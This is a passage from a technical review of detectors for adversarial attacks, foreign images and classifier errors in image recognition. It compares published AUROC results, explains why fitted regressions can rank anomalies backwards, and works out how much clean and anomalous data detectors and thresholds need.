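| One-step | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| Iterative, stops early | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.816 | 0.817 |
| Iterative, 50 steps | 0.998 | 0.916 | 0.973 | 0.027 |
| Saliency-map | 0.959 | 0.899 | 0.874 | 0.868 |
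| Carlini–Wagner | 0.989 | 0.933 | 0.914 | 0.913 |

The dimensionality detector lost at most 0.08. It also did better on three of the unfamiliar attacks than on the one-step attack it was fitted to, because one-step images are harder to detect with this statistic.

The dropout variance detector shows more clearly what can go wrong, because it uses only one statistic. A logistic regression on one number can only keep the order of the inputs or reverse it, so its AUROC on a given test should be either some value A or 1 − A, whatever anomalies the developer used for fitting. The table fits this closely. Three of the unfamiliar attacks give almost the same figure as before, and the 50-step attack gives 0.027 instead of 0.973, which is exactly 1 − 0.973. The statistic still separated attacked images from the others almost perfectly, but the weight had the wrong sign. The 50-step attack usually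 lowers the variance. Ma and colleagues suggest this may be because it carries images too far past the class boundary for dropout to change the answer much.

Kernel density fits the rule less well. It is also a single number, but its AUROC on the 50-step attack fell from 0.987 to 0.897. Ma and colleagues rescaled the attacked test data to match the fitting data, which may have caused some of the difference.

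The sign can be wrong even when a detector is fitted and tested on the same attack. On handwritten digits, dropout variance then had an AUROC of 0.32 for the one-step attack and 0.25 for the 50-step attack. This may be because a one-number logistic regression takes the sign of its weight from the averages of the two groups, while AUROC depends on the order of individual inputs. A few attacked images with very high variance can raise their group's average even if most attacked images have low variance.

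Lee and colleagues ran a similar test of the Mahalanobis distance with two newer convolutional networks, DenseNet and ResNet. They replaced the saliency-map attack with DeepFool, which moves an image just across the nearest class boundary. When fitted and tested on the same attack, their detector beat local intrinsic dimensionality in 23 of 24 pairings of network, dataset and attack. When they fitted it on the one-step attack and tested it on the others, its score fell by less than 0.02 in 14 of 18 pairings. The only two large drops were for DeepFool on ResNet, from 0.92 to 0.78 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.96 to 0.72 on house numbers.

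The comparison also included a regression on kernel density and the maximum softmax probability. On DenseNet with CIFAR-10, its AUROC for detecting the Basic Iterative Method was 0.97 when fitted on that attack and 0.03 when fitted on the one-step attack. The softmax probability is the likely cause, since it may need opposite weights for the two attacks, as it does for errors and attacked images.

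### Foreign images in 2018

To test detection of foreign images, Lee and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers in turn as clean data. They took anomalies from the other datasets and from two further collections, TinyImageNet and LSUN, which gave 18 combinations of clean data, anomalies and network across the two networks. They mainly compared their method with ODIN, which rescales the logits and shifts the pixels slightly before taking the maximum softmax probability.

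One test on a ResNet, with CIFAR-10 as clean data and house numbers as anomalies, shows how much each part of the method contributes. All detection rates are at a false-positive rate of 5%. The plain maximum softmax probability detected 32% of the house numbers, the Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer detected 55%, and a regression on the distances from several layers detected 91%. Adding pixel shifts raised this to 96%, compared with 87% for ODIN.

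Those regressions had learned from images of the same foreign dataset that supplied the test. Under that condition the AUROC was at least 0.97 in all 18 pairings. Lee and colleagues then repeated the experiment with one-step adversarial images as the only anomalies for fitting. In 15 pairings the AUROC stayed above 0.91. The other three all involved ResNet on CIFAR-100:

| Foreign images | AUROC, fitted on the same foreign images | AUROC, fitted on attacked images | Detection rate, same foreign images | Detection rate, attacked images |
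|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.984 | 0.844 | 92% | 42% |
| TinyImageNet | 0.982 | 0.879 | 91% | 70% |
| LSUN | 0.982 | 0.823 | 91% | 57% |

The detection rates, again at a false-positive rate of 5%, fall much more sharply than the AUROCs. Even so, the maximum softmax probability detected only about 20% in each of these cases. Lee and colleagues write that their detector, fitted without any foreign images, outperforms ODIN even when ODIN is tuned with them. By AUROC, that holds in 13 of the 18 pairings, and ODIN is ahead in four.

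The 2018 results were therefore fairly encouraging. A regression on distances usually lost a modest amount of accuracy when tested on a new type of anomaly, and only the older methods used for comparison failed completely.

### A longer statistic vector

In 2021, Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues tried to extract more from a single layer with DeClaW, the system described in *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning*. DeClaW compares each of the 40,960 activations in one late layer with the usual mean and standard deviation of its channel, then summarizes the comparisons in 176 statistics. Some count unusually high or low activations, others add up how far they deviate, and many compare a 23-bin histogram of the activations with the histogram for clean images. A small neural network takes these statistics as input.

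Eleven attacks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs produced about 102,000 attacked images. The clean data were all 60,000 photographs in CIFAR-10. The detector was fitted on 70% of the vectors and tested on the rest. It correctly classified 96% of attacked images and 93% of clean ones, so its false-positive rate was 7%.

The test was fairly easy. Every attack in it also appeared in the detector's training data. All eleven attacks altered the same photographs, so unless the split kept all versions of each photograph together, the detector may have been trained on one altered copy and tested on another. The clean set also contained photographs used to train the classifier, and their activations may be more regular than those of new photographs.

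DeClaW also identifies the type of attack, with an accuracy of about 93%. Manohar-Alers and colleagues reached that figure by merging attacks that the system often confused, which necessarily raises the accuracy. Six of the eleven attacks, including Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, ended up in one group, while the one-step attack and the Basic Iterative Method each remained separate. This grouping is relevant to new attacks because a detector fitted to one attack should catch another that leaves nearly the same statistics. DeepFool and the one-step attack were easy to tell apart here, and the Mahalanobis detector had its largest losses on the same combination in 2018, although the statistics and networks were different.

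### Errors, foreign images and attacks in one comparison

In December 2025, Capelli and colleagues published a comparison that covers all the kinds of anomaly with the same two networks: VGG16, an older convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They took versions already trained on ImageNet and adapted them to CIFAR-100, where VGG16 classified 77.0% of test images correctly and ViT-B/16 86.6%. Foreign images came from the house-number dataset and from Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes. The attacks were the Basic Iterative Method, its close relative PGD (projected gradient descent), Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. The researchers counted an attacked image only if the classifier had labelled the original correctly and the altered version incorrectly.

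Their own method, MACS, checks whether the layers agree on a class and needs no anomalies for fitting. They ran the Mahalanobis detector in three forms. The one-layer form uses only the distance at the last hidden layer, without regression. The other two combine distances from several layers with a logistic regression, fitted either on the kind of anomaly in the test or on other kinds. "Other kinds" means the other foreign dataset for tests on foreign images, and the other three attacks together for tests on an attack. Each cell gives the AUROC for VGG16 first, then for ViT-B/16.

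| Test | Maximum softmax | MACS | Feature Squeezing | Mahalanobis, one layer | Mahalanobis regression, same kind | Mahalanobis regression, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own errors | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.87 | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.46 / 0.72 | 0.61 / 0.56 | not tested |
| Scenes (Places365) | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.69 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.03 |
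| House numbers | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.86 / 0.94 | 0.45 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.82 / 0.51 |
| Basic Iterative Method | 0.51 / 0.56 | 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.42 / 0.75 | 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.70 / 0.83 |
| PGD | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.79 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.56 / 0.80 | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.90 / 0.98 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.47 / 0.74 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.57 |
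| DeepFool | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.57 / 0.87 | 0.94 / 0.98 | 0.87 / 0.97 |

For ordinary errors, no detector beats the maximum softmax probability, and only DOC, another score computed from the softmax output, matches it. This makes sense because many errors occur on images that could belong to two classes, and the classifier's probabilities directly reflect that ambiguity. A photograph that could show either an otter or a beaver may still be close to clean data at every layer.

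Capelli and colleagues point out that MACS let through slightly fewer errors than the softmax probability at a threshold that passes 95% of correct classifications. MACS let through 63% of errors on VGG16, against 65% for softmax, and 55% on ViT-B/16, against 57%. This advantage is too small to matter much, because ViT-B/16 made only about 1,340 errors on the test images, and chance alone moves such a share by more than one percentage point.

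The Mahalanobis regression was poor at detecting the network's errors, although it was trained on examples of them. Those examples came from the images used to train the network. A network misclassifies few of its own training images, and those few may be mislabelled or otherwise odd, which would make them poor examples of the errors it makes on new images.

How well the softmax probability detects an attack depends on when the attack stops. As configured here, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool stop once the wrong class is barely ahead, so the network has low confidence in the attacked image and the softmax probability can detect it. The Basic Iterative Method and PGD continue until the network is confident in the wrong class, and the softmax probability then does no better than guessing. DOC shows the same pattern. Weighting output scores of this kind can't help much if attacked and clean images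 have the same distribution of confidence.

Detectors that use the activations do much better on the two high-confidence attacks, but the output scores are still useful. On Carlini–Wagner images, the Mahalanobis regression reached only 0.65 on VGG16 and 0.60 on ViT-B/16, far below the softmax probability, which the classifier computes anyway. A statistic vector containing both would probably do better than either alone, but Capelli and colleagues did not test one.

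### How a detector can rank anomalies backwards

The most striking result was for detecting scenes with ViT-B/16, where the regression fitted on scenes had an AUROC of 0.99 and the one fitted on house numbers had an AUROC of 0.03. An AUROC of 0.03 means that the second regression separated the two groups almost perfectly but ranked them in the wrong order, whereas a score with no information would give about 0.5. Subtracting its score from 1 would give an AUROC of 0.97. The one-layer distance, which involves no regression, also reached 0.97 on these images, so the activations clearly contained the information needed to detect them.

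Capelli and colleagues attribute the drop to the choice of fitting data but don't explain the reversal. A wrong sign on a single statistic explained the reversal with dropout variance. With several statistics, a reversal can occur even if every distance is higher for every kind of anomaly.

An invented example with two layers shows how. Measure each distance in standard deviations from its clean average, so that clean images average (0, 0). House numbers average (2, 1) and scenes average (1, 5.5), which means both kinds are farther away than clean images at both layers. Suppose also that the two distances have a correlation of 0.8 within each group, and that all groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread. A logistic regression on clean images and house numbers then arrives at the weights

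w = V⁻¹ · (2, 1) = (3.33, −1.67),

where V is the matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere.

Layer 2 gets a negative weight although house numbers have a raised distance there. In clean images, a high distance at layer 1 usually comes with a high distance at layer 2. House numbers stand out because their distance at layer 1 is high compared with their distance at layer 2, and the regression exploits this by subtracting the second from the first. The weighted sums are on average

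- clean images: 0
- house numbers: 3.33 · 2 − 1.67 · 1 = 5.0
- scenes: 3.33 · 1 − 1.67 · 5.5 = −5.8

The AUROC is 0.94 for house numbers and 0.03 for scenes. The scenes are much farther from the clean data than the house numbers are, yet the detector gives them lower anomaly scores than clean images.

Something similar may have happened in the transformer. Each of its layers adds an update to a running list of activations, so distances at neighbouring layers are probably strongly correlated. VGG16's layers don't add updates this way, and its regression, when fitted on house numbers, still had an AUROC of 0.99 on scenes. But only one network of each type was tested, so the difference could have other causes.

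Reversing the score would not help, because the regression fitted on house numbers reached an AUROC of 0.95 on house numbers, which would become 0.05. A developer could instead forbid negative weights on distances, since being far from clean data should never make an input look safer. In the invented example, the weight of layer 2 would then be zero, and the AUROCs would be 0.92 for house numbers and 0.76 for scenes. The detector would be slightly worse on the familiar anomaly, and it could not treat unusual closeness to the clean data as a sign of an anomaly. Anomalies that lie unusually close may exist, since the one-layer distance on VGG16 had an AUROC of 0.45 for house numbers.

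In the opposite direction, with the regression fitted on scenes and tested on house numbers, the transformer's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.51, which is close to random. The one-layer distance still reached 0.90 on the same images, so the regression had again lost information that was present in the activations.

Detection accuracy fell far less on unfamiliar attacks than on unfamiliar foreign images. The largest drop was 0.11, for Carlini–Wagner on VGG16. However, the attack test was easier, because each regression was trained on three other attacks, which for PGD included the very similar Basic Iterative Method. The regression for unfamiliar foreign images was trained on one dataset of a single type of object. Training on a wider mixture might have prevented the reversal, because a direction that makes one kind of anomaly look safe would then have reduced the regression's accuracy on another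 kind.

### Detectors fitted to clean data alone

MACS avoids this risk because it is fitted without any anomalies. On ViT-B/16, its AUROCs for foreign images were 0.88 and 0.90, far better than those of the regression fitted on the wrong foreign dataset. But the regression fitted on the right dataset beat MACS by 0.14 on VGG16 and 0.11 on ViT-B/16 for scenes, and by 0.13 and 0.11 for PGD. On VGG16, even the regression fitted on the wrong foreign dataset did slightly better than MACS on house numbers and much better on scenes.

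Other detectors fitted on clean data alone also beat MACS on some tests. The one-layer Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC 0.09 higher for scenes on the transformer. On VGG16, Feature Squeezing, which compares the outputs for an image and its filtered copies, beat MACS by more than 0.1 on both high-confidence attacks. But the one-layer distance failed on VGG16, and Feature Squeezing was weaker than MACS on scenes. The main advantage of MACS is that its AUROC was at least 0.78 on every test in the table.

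To imitate a system that must use one threshold for all anomalies, Capelli and colleagues also kept each detector's threshold from the test on the classifier's errors and measured the share of anomalies it missed. They averaged the results over 12 tests: the classifier's errors, five strengths of image corruption, two foreign datasets and four attacks. MACS missed 60% of anomalies on VGG16 and 53% on ViT-B/16. The softmax probability missed 63% and 60%, and Feature Squeezing missed 60% and 57%. The Mahalanobis regression, fitted on errors for this test, missed 83% and 91%.

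A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many bad inputs. On the transformer, MACS had an AUROC of 0.95 for Carlini–Wagner images but passed 30% of them. The averages also depend on the choice of tests, and five of the twelve use corrupted images. MACS passed about 80% of the most mildly corrupted images, but the classifier may well label many of those correctly, in which case MACS was right to pass them. Over the four attacks alone, Feature Squeezing passed 36% of the images on VGG16 and MACS passed 59%.

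Layer Regression, which predicts late activations from early ones, has far higher published figures. Mumcu and Yilmaz tested it on six networks and seven attacks, and its AUROC averaged 0.98 on ImageNet and 0.97 on CIFAR-100. Its worst result was 0.85, for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 under ANDA, a recent attack designed to fool networks other than the one used to compute it. Across all six networks on CIFAR-100, it averaged 0.95 under ANDA and 0.96 under PGD. It also averaged 0.93 on attacked videos and 0.99 on speech recordings altered by the one-step attack.

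The figures for the rival methods need more caution. Mumcu and Yilmaz compared Layer Regression with six fast defences, none of which averaged above 0.66 on either dataset. Five of them were designed to clean up an image and not to detect anything. Mumcu and Yilmaz turned them into detectors by checking whether the classifier's label changed after the clean-up. Such a detector gives only a yes or a no, so its AUROC is

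(1 + detection rate − false-positive rate) / 2,

and it has no graded score that could rank inputs more finely. The comparison included neither the Mahalanobis distance nor local intrinsic dimensionality. It therefore doesn't establish whether Layer Regression is more accurate than a regression fitted on attacked images.

EPS-AD, one of the stronger rivals, is in effect a raw-sample detector. It processes the image itself with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. In a smaller test with 1,000 images, three networks and the same seven attacks, EPS-AD and Layer Regression both averaged about 0.99, so using the raw image made no difference to accuracy there. When Mumcu and Yilmaz halved the permitted pixel change for PGD on a vision transformer, EPS-AD's accuracy dropped considerably, while Layer Regression's hardly changed.

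All these tests of Layer Regression used attacks, which barely change the early layers. An image of a house number or a blurred photograph differs from clean data starting at the first layer. Layer Regression might still produce large prediction errors on such images, because the small network was not trained on anything like them, but that is a different mechanism and would have to be tested separately.

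### The same method in different experiments

Published results for one method can differ more between papers than results for different methods differ within one paper. Feature Squeezing is the most extreme case. On CIFAR-100, Capelli and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.91 for detecting PGD attacks on VGG16, while Mumcu and Yilmaz report 0.02 on VGG19, a slightly deeper network of the same family. In both experiments, the attack could change each pixel by up to about 8 of 255 brightness levels.

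A value of 0.02 is another reversed ranking. If an attack moves an image far into the wrong class, mild filtering may leave the classifier's output unchanged, while slightly shifting the output for a clean image near a class boundary. Attacked images would then look more stable than clean ones. Whether this happens could depend on the choice of filters and the number of attack steps, and Capelli and colleagues note that Feature Squeezing depends on choosing filters that suit the attack. Part of Layer Regression's large lead over Feature Squeezing therefore comes from a reversed score that a handful of labelled attacks would have corrected.

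Reported results for local intrinsic dimensionality and the Mahalanobis distance also vary between papers. For dimensionality on Carlini–Wagner images from CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99, while Lee and colleagues obtained 0.80 and 0.82 with their two networks. For the Mahalanobis regression on Carlini–Wagner images from CIFAR-100, Lee and colleagues report 0.92 with ResNet, while Capelli and colleagues found 0.65 and 0.60 with other networks. Each paper chose its own networks, attack settings and amount of fitting data, so we can't tell from the published numbers which choice matters most. In most of these comparisons, the paper's own method also scores highest, and its inventors have usually had more practice tuning it than the others.

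Capelli and colleagues give a single value for each AUROC, from one trained copy of each network. Repeated runs would help to separate real differences from luck. Their result for unfamiliar foreign images rests on four values, 0.99 and 0.82 for VGG16 and 0.03 and 0.51 for ViT-B/16. These are enough to show that a regression on distances can fail completely on a new kind of anomaly, but far too few to estimate how often this would happen with the foreign inputs that a hospital or a factory receives, which probably resemble neither street scenes nor house numbers.

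## Experiments on how much training data is needed

A hospital that wants to fit a detector on the foreign scans it receives may have thousands of clean scans but only a dozen foreign ones. Whether that is enough depends on what the data is for. Computing the reference statistics and setting the threshold require only clean inputs, while fitting the weights of a logistic regression also requires labelled anomalies. Most of this has to be repeated for a new classifier. The amounts of data differ enormously, and one detector described below needs only ten anomalies but also half a million other samples.

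### How many numbers there are to estimate

A logistic regression on d statistics has d + 1 parameters. If the true relation has the form that the regression assumes, a standard large-sample result puts the average price of estimating them from n examples at about

(d + 1) / (2n),

measured in the loss per input that training minimises. With ten statistics this is 0.03 for 200 examples and 0.003 for 2,000, while a detector that always answers 50% has a loss of 0.69. The 1,000 clean and 1,000 foreign images that Lee and colleagues used were therefore ample for a regression on a few distances. The formula only covers new inputs from the same mixture, though. More photographs of house numbers do nothing for a detector that will face street scenes.

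Computing the distances themselves takes far more data. A covariance matrix over 512 activations contains 131,328 distinct numbers. Lee and colleagues share one matrix among all classes, so on CIFAR-100 they can estimate it from all 50,000 training images. With a separate matrix for each class, they would have only 500 images to estimate each one, and about 13 million numbers to estimate in total.

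The Mahalanobis distance can't be computed from 500 images in 512 dimensions without some correction. Two points in a plane always lie on a line, so a covariance matrix computed from them has zero variance at right angles to that line. The Mahalanobis distance divides by this variance, so any new point off the line would be infinitely far away. Similarly, 500 images leave at least 13 of the 512 directions with no variance.

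Having somewhat more images than activations doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction. The smallest variance in a matrix estimated from n images with q activations each is then roughly

(1 − √(q/n))².

For 512 activations, this gives 0.006 with 600 images, 0.24 with 2,000 and 0.81 with 50,000. The squared distance along that direction is therefore about 170 times too large with 600 images, 4 times with 2,000 and 1.2 times with 50,000. A few harmless deviations can then outweigh everything else in the score.

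In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fit a separate covariance matrix for each class, written as the entry-by-entry product of a matrix shared by all classes and a class-specific one. They leave out images or single activations that look like outliers. To keep the matrices invertible, they compress the activations by random projection and then keep the smallest variance above a fixed minimum. On CIFAR-10, their detector matched or beat the older Mahalanobis detector against the one-step attack and the Basic Iterative Method. On CIFAR-100, it did worse against Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, and they write that unstable covariance estimates are the likely cause.

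This explanation is plausible because CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it by varying the number of images. Another possible cause is that the random projection discards the directions in which these attacks show up. Their detector also takes activations from one chosen layer, while the older one combines several.

A developer can avoid the covariance matrix by assuming that the statistics are independent. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Fisher, Shahar and Resheff, 2024) does this with statistics called fingerprints, each the average of a small random set of activations from the last layers. For each class, a fingerprint needs only a mean and a variance for clean images and another pair for attacked ones. With 512 fingerprints, that is 2,048 numbers per class, compared with more than 260,000 for two full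 covariance matrices. If the fingerprints are correlated, the detector counts the same evidence several times and becomes overconfident, although it may still rank inputs well by how likely they are to be attacks.

The method needs attacked images for every class, so a classifier with a thousand classes requires many of them. It also keeps only the fingerprints whose averages differ enough between clean and attacked images, relative to their spread. This selection is unreliable with small samples. With 50 images in each group, the measured difference has a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations, so a fingerprint with no real difference will appear to differ by 0.6 standard deviations or more about once in 370 tries. A search through thousands of candidates will find several of these. Fisher and colleagues also offer a version fitted on clean images alone, but it has to skip the selection,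 which requires attacked images.

### Ten adversarial images and half a million others

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses the smallest set of anomalies. Its detector, SAEgis, protects a vision-language model, which takes an image and answers in text. The model has no fixed list of classes, but SAEgis uses its activations in the same way as it would a classifier's.

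SAEgis first rewrites the activations with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that translates each list of activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, from which it can rebuild the original list. Here there are 32,768 features, and at most 64 are active for any one patch of the image. The developer runs 800 clean images and a few adversarial ones through the model and gives every feature a score for each image:

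score = (highest activation over all patches) · log(1 + number of patches where the feature is active).

The detector uses the 256 features whose average score rises most from clean to adversarial images. A new image's anomaly score is the number of these features that are active, averaged over the patches.

With ten adversarial images, SAEgis had an F1 score of about 80%. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Half the test set was adversarial, so a detector that flags everything would get 67%. If the false-positive rate was at its target of 2%, an F1 of 80% means SAEgis caught about 68% of the attacks. With 100 adversarial images, F1 was 92% to 97%, depending on the attack. The result is more impressive because the selection used medical images and the test used ordinary photographs. But it comes from one layer and one pair of datasets, and a different set of ten images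 might have given a rather different score.

Ten images would be hopeless for an ordinary logistic regression on all the features. With 32,769 parameters and 810 images, it could almost certainly fit any labelling perfectly, including a random one. The difference between two averages is a cruder measure but a steadier one. If a feature's score has standard deviation σ, the error of the difference is about

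σ · √(1/n_a + 1/n_c)

for n_a adversarial and n_c clean images. That is 0.32σ with 10 and 800, and 0.11σ with 100 and 800. Doubling the clean images in the first case changes almost nothing, because the smaller group dominates the error.

This error matters because there are so many candidate features. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, the 256 largest differences among 32,768 features unrelated to the attack would be at least 0.77σ with ten adversarial images and at least 0.26σ with 100. A feature with a real but modest response to attacks can therefore rank below unrelated features and be missed with ten images, but be selected with 100.

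The autoencoder also needed 500,000 samples for its own training. These samples came from a public dataset and needed no anomaly labels, so they were fairly easy to get. But the autoencoder works for only one location in one model, so a developer who switches to another model has to train a new autoencoder.

### A linear classifier with a shrinking training set

Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, varied the amount of data on a much larger scale. To detect anomalies, in this case computer-generated images, they trained a linear classifier on the 768 output features of an unchanged CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. They trained the classifier on real photographs and images from a single older generator, ProGAN, then tested it on images from other generators.

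The researchers cut the full training set of 720,000 images to 200,000, 80,000, 20,000 and 8,000. The size mattered less for generators in the same family as ProGAN than for diffusion models, which work differently. Even for diffusion models, they report that a third or a quarter of the images was enough to avoid a large drop in performance. By the formula above, training a classifier of this size on 8,000 images raises its loss on familiar material by only about 0.05, so we would expect the familiar family to need fewer images. The formula doesn't apply to new generators.

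The same paper includes a rare direct comparison with a raw-sample detector. Ojha and colleagues trained all the weights of the CLIP image network on the 720,000 images, so that it could learn its own features for the task. Its average precision (the area under the precision–recall curve) across all test generators was 73%, compared with 93% for the linear classifier. A ResNet-50 trained the same way reached 82% to 84%. These networks had learned to detect traces that ProGAN leaves in its images, and they classified almost any image without those traces as real.

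In this experiment, training fewer weights gave a better detector from the same images. Only the linear classifier was also trained on smaller sets, so the experiment doesn't show how much more data a raw-sample detector would need to catch up, or whether it would catch up at all. The linear classifier's success also depended on the data used to train CLIP, because the features already contained much of what the classifier would otherwise have had to learn. It did much worse with features from networks trained on ImageNet, which is far smaller than CLIP's training set.

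### Clean data for the threshold

A false-positive rate f measured on n clean inputs has a standard error of √(f(1 − f)/n). If the true rate is 1%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points with 1,000 inputs and 0.1 points with 10,000. Ten false alarms among 1,000 clean inputs are compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%.

When the false alarm rate is low, the relative error in measuring it is about one divided by the square root of the number of false alarms. Measuring the rate to within 10% of its value therefore takes about 100 false alarms. That requires 10,000 clean inputs if the rate is 1%, and a million if it is 0.01%, the rate a detector needs when only one input in 10,000 is an anomaly. If a detector raises no false alarms on 10,000 clean inputs, its true rate could still be 0.03%. When anomalies are rare, setting the threshold can easily take more data than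 training the detector, although it only takes clean inputs, which are the easiest to collect.

Using the same images to estimate the reference statistics and set the detection threshold raises the false-positive rate, especially when there are few images. Suppose the activations follow a Gaussian distribution exactly, and a developer estimates the mean and covariance of 512 activations from 2,000 clean images. The squared distances of these images from the mean will average about 512, and 95% will be below 557. New clean images will average about 689, because the estimated covariance partly fits chance variation in the first 2,000. A threshold of 557 would therefore flag more than 99% of new clean images instead of the intended 5%. With 50,000 reference images, the same mistake would raise the false-positive rate to only about 7%.

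SAEgis sets its threshold using separate images, but only 100 of them, which is very few. The threshold is the 98th percentile of the scores of these clean images, and *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* claims that this keeps the false alarm rate to 2% at most. That is true for those 100 images, but on new images from the same source, a threshold set this way gives a false alarm rate of 3% on average, with a 23% chance that the true rate is above 4%.

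A change of image source hurts detection much more. In one test, where the developer's images were ordinary photographs and the new ones were medical, SAEgis caught 92 of 100 attacked images with a precision of 69%, which works out to 41 false alarms among 100 clean images. The same paper tested a simpler detector that compares each image's activations with the clean and adversarial averages. When moved from medical images to photographs, it flagged every clean photograph under two of the three attacks. More calibration images from the old source would only have estimated the wrong threshold more precisely. A few hundred clean images from the new source would have helped a lot, and they need no labels as long as almost none of them are anomalies.

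### When the classifier is replaced

If a hospital upgrades its classifier, the old detector's weights no longer match the activations it reads. Activation 7 in the new network has no particular relation to activation 7 in the old one, even if both networks have the same shape. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested how much new data the developer then needs and whether the old detector can reduce that amount. They switched the classifier from ResNet18 to the deeper ResNet34, from ResNet34 to ResNet18, and from ResNet18 to MobileNetV2, a network from a different family, designed for phones.

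Their detector averages the channels at four points in the classifier and projects each result to a vector of 128 numbers. A small neural network then compares the four vectors with one another and returns the anomaly score. After the switch, GraphRectify keeps this network as it is and trains new projections for the new classifier. It also passes every image through the old classifier and uses the old vectors u to correct the new vectors v:

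v' = v + 0.1 · tanh(R(v, u)),

where R is another small trained network. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, no number in v can move by more than 0.1. The alternative is to forget the old detector and train one of the same design from scratch. Both versions learn from clean images and attacked copies of them.

The table gives the AUROC for training from scratch first, then for GraphRectify, averaged over the three switches and four attacks. STL-10 has photographs in ten classes and far fewer labelled images than CIFAR-10.

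| Share of the training images | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.867 / 0.826 | 0.727 / 0.564 | 0.771 / 0.903 |
| 5% | 0.910 / 0.933 | 0.802 / 0.758 | 0.838 / 0.944 |
| 10% | 0.916 / 0.943 | 0.821 / 0.819 | 0.830 / 0.947 |
| 25% | 0.905 / 0.942 | 0.824 / 0.869 | 0.834 / 0.943 |
| 100% | 0.888 / 0.932 | 0.840 / 0.870 | 0.821 / 0.954 |

A detector trained from scratch on 1% of the CIFAR-10 images (420 images) and their attacked copies had an AUROC of 0.867, and more data never raised it by more than 0.05. Judging by its layer sizes, this detector has about 225,000 parameters when the classifier is a ResNet, hundreds of times the number of images. Parameter counts help show when there is too little data for a covariance matrix, which has to be inverted, but they are a poor guide to how much data a neural network needs when its training is stopped early.

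With 5% of the data or more, GraphRectify did better on average than training a detector from scratch, and its overall AUROC was 0.877 against 0.840. With 1% of the data, training from scratch did better on average, 0.789 against 0.764. Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest that a few hundred images are too few to fit GraphRectify's projections and corrections reliably, and that the detector trained from scratch is simpler. But when the new classifier is a ResNet, GraphRectify trains about 223,000 weights, practically as many as training from scratch does, so the detector trained from scratch isn't simpler in that respect.

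Short training may also explain GraphRectify's disadvantage with little data. Each training step used a batch of 128 images, with at most 20 steps per pass through the data. There were five passes for CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and 30 for house numbers. One percent of STL-10 is about 91 images, so GraphRectify trained for only five steps and was barely better than guessing. Training from scratch was ahead in the three cases with 20 steps or fewer, the two methods were level at 40 steps, and GraphRectify was ahead in every case with about 85 steps or more. On house numbers, even 1% of the data gave at least 180 steps, and GraphRectify led by 0.13. More passes over the same few images might have removed the disadvantage.

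The limit on steps also affects the bottom row. On CIFAR-10, five passes of 20 batches cover at most 12,800 of the 42,000 training images, so the lack of improvement between 25% and 100% is not evidence that more data would be useless.

Reusing the old detector without any new data failed, with an AUROC of 0.30 overall and 0.14 for the switch to MobileNetV2. Vashagh and Razavi-Far interpret values below 0.5 as a sign that the new classifier doesn't preserve the old order of scores. Their attacks may be partly responsible, since each one also altered the image to lower the detector's score. Attacked images would then score lower than clean ones even if the detector had no information about the new classifier. A drawback of GraphRectify is that the old classifier has to keep running alongside the new one for every input.

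### Stored vectors and privacy

These detectors need raw samples only until the activations have been recorded, though people sometimes describe them as needing none. Fisher and colleagues run every clean and attacked image through the classifier once and store the activations in two tables, with one row per activation and one column per image. All later steps use only the tables. A hospital could work this way, delete its copies of the scans and send the tables to an outside company that fits the detector.

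A developer who deletes the scans can't compute new vectors when the classifier changes. The stored vectors came from the old classifier, and computing new ones requires the images. The developer also has to make the attacked images again for the new classifier, starting from clean originals. GraphRectify needs the images too, since it runs each training image through both classifiers. A hospital that expects to upgrade its classifier every year would have to keep its scans or collect new ones.

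How much privacy the deletion buys depends on what the vectors contain. Someone who has both the classifier and a stored vector s* can search for an image x that produces it, by changing the pixels step by step to reduce

‖s(x) − s*‖².

This uses the same technique as an adversarial attack, but for a different goal. Researchers have used it to recover recognisable pictures from the activations of image classifiers, and have also done so with networks trained to turn activations back into images. Early layers' activations generally reveal more detail than late ones', because they still contain information about what is where in the picture. Tables of raw activations should therefore count as sensitive if the images are.

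A vector of ten statistics is much safer against reconstruction, because countless different images share it. But someone who already has a copy of a scan can still run it through the classifier and check whether the resulting vector is in the table. Ten statistics with three digits each allow up to 10³⁰ combinations, so an accidental match is very unlikely. Some statistics also reveal sensitive information directly, such as a tumour classifier's logits, which are a medical finding about a patient. Rounding the statistics or adding noise reduces both problems, presumably with some loss of accuracy.

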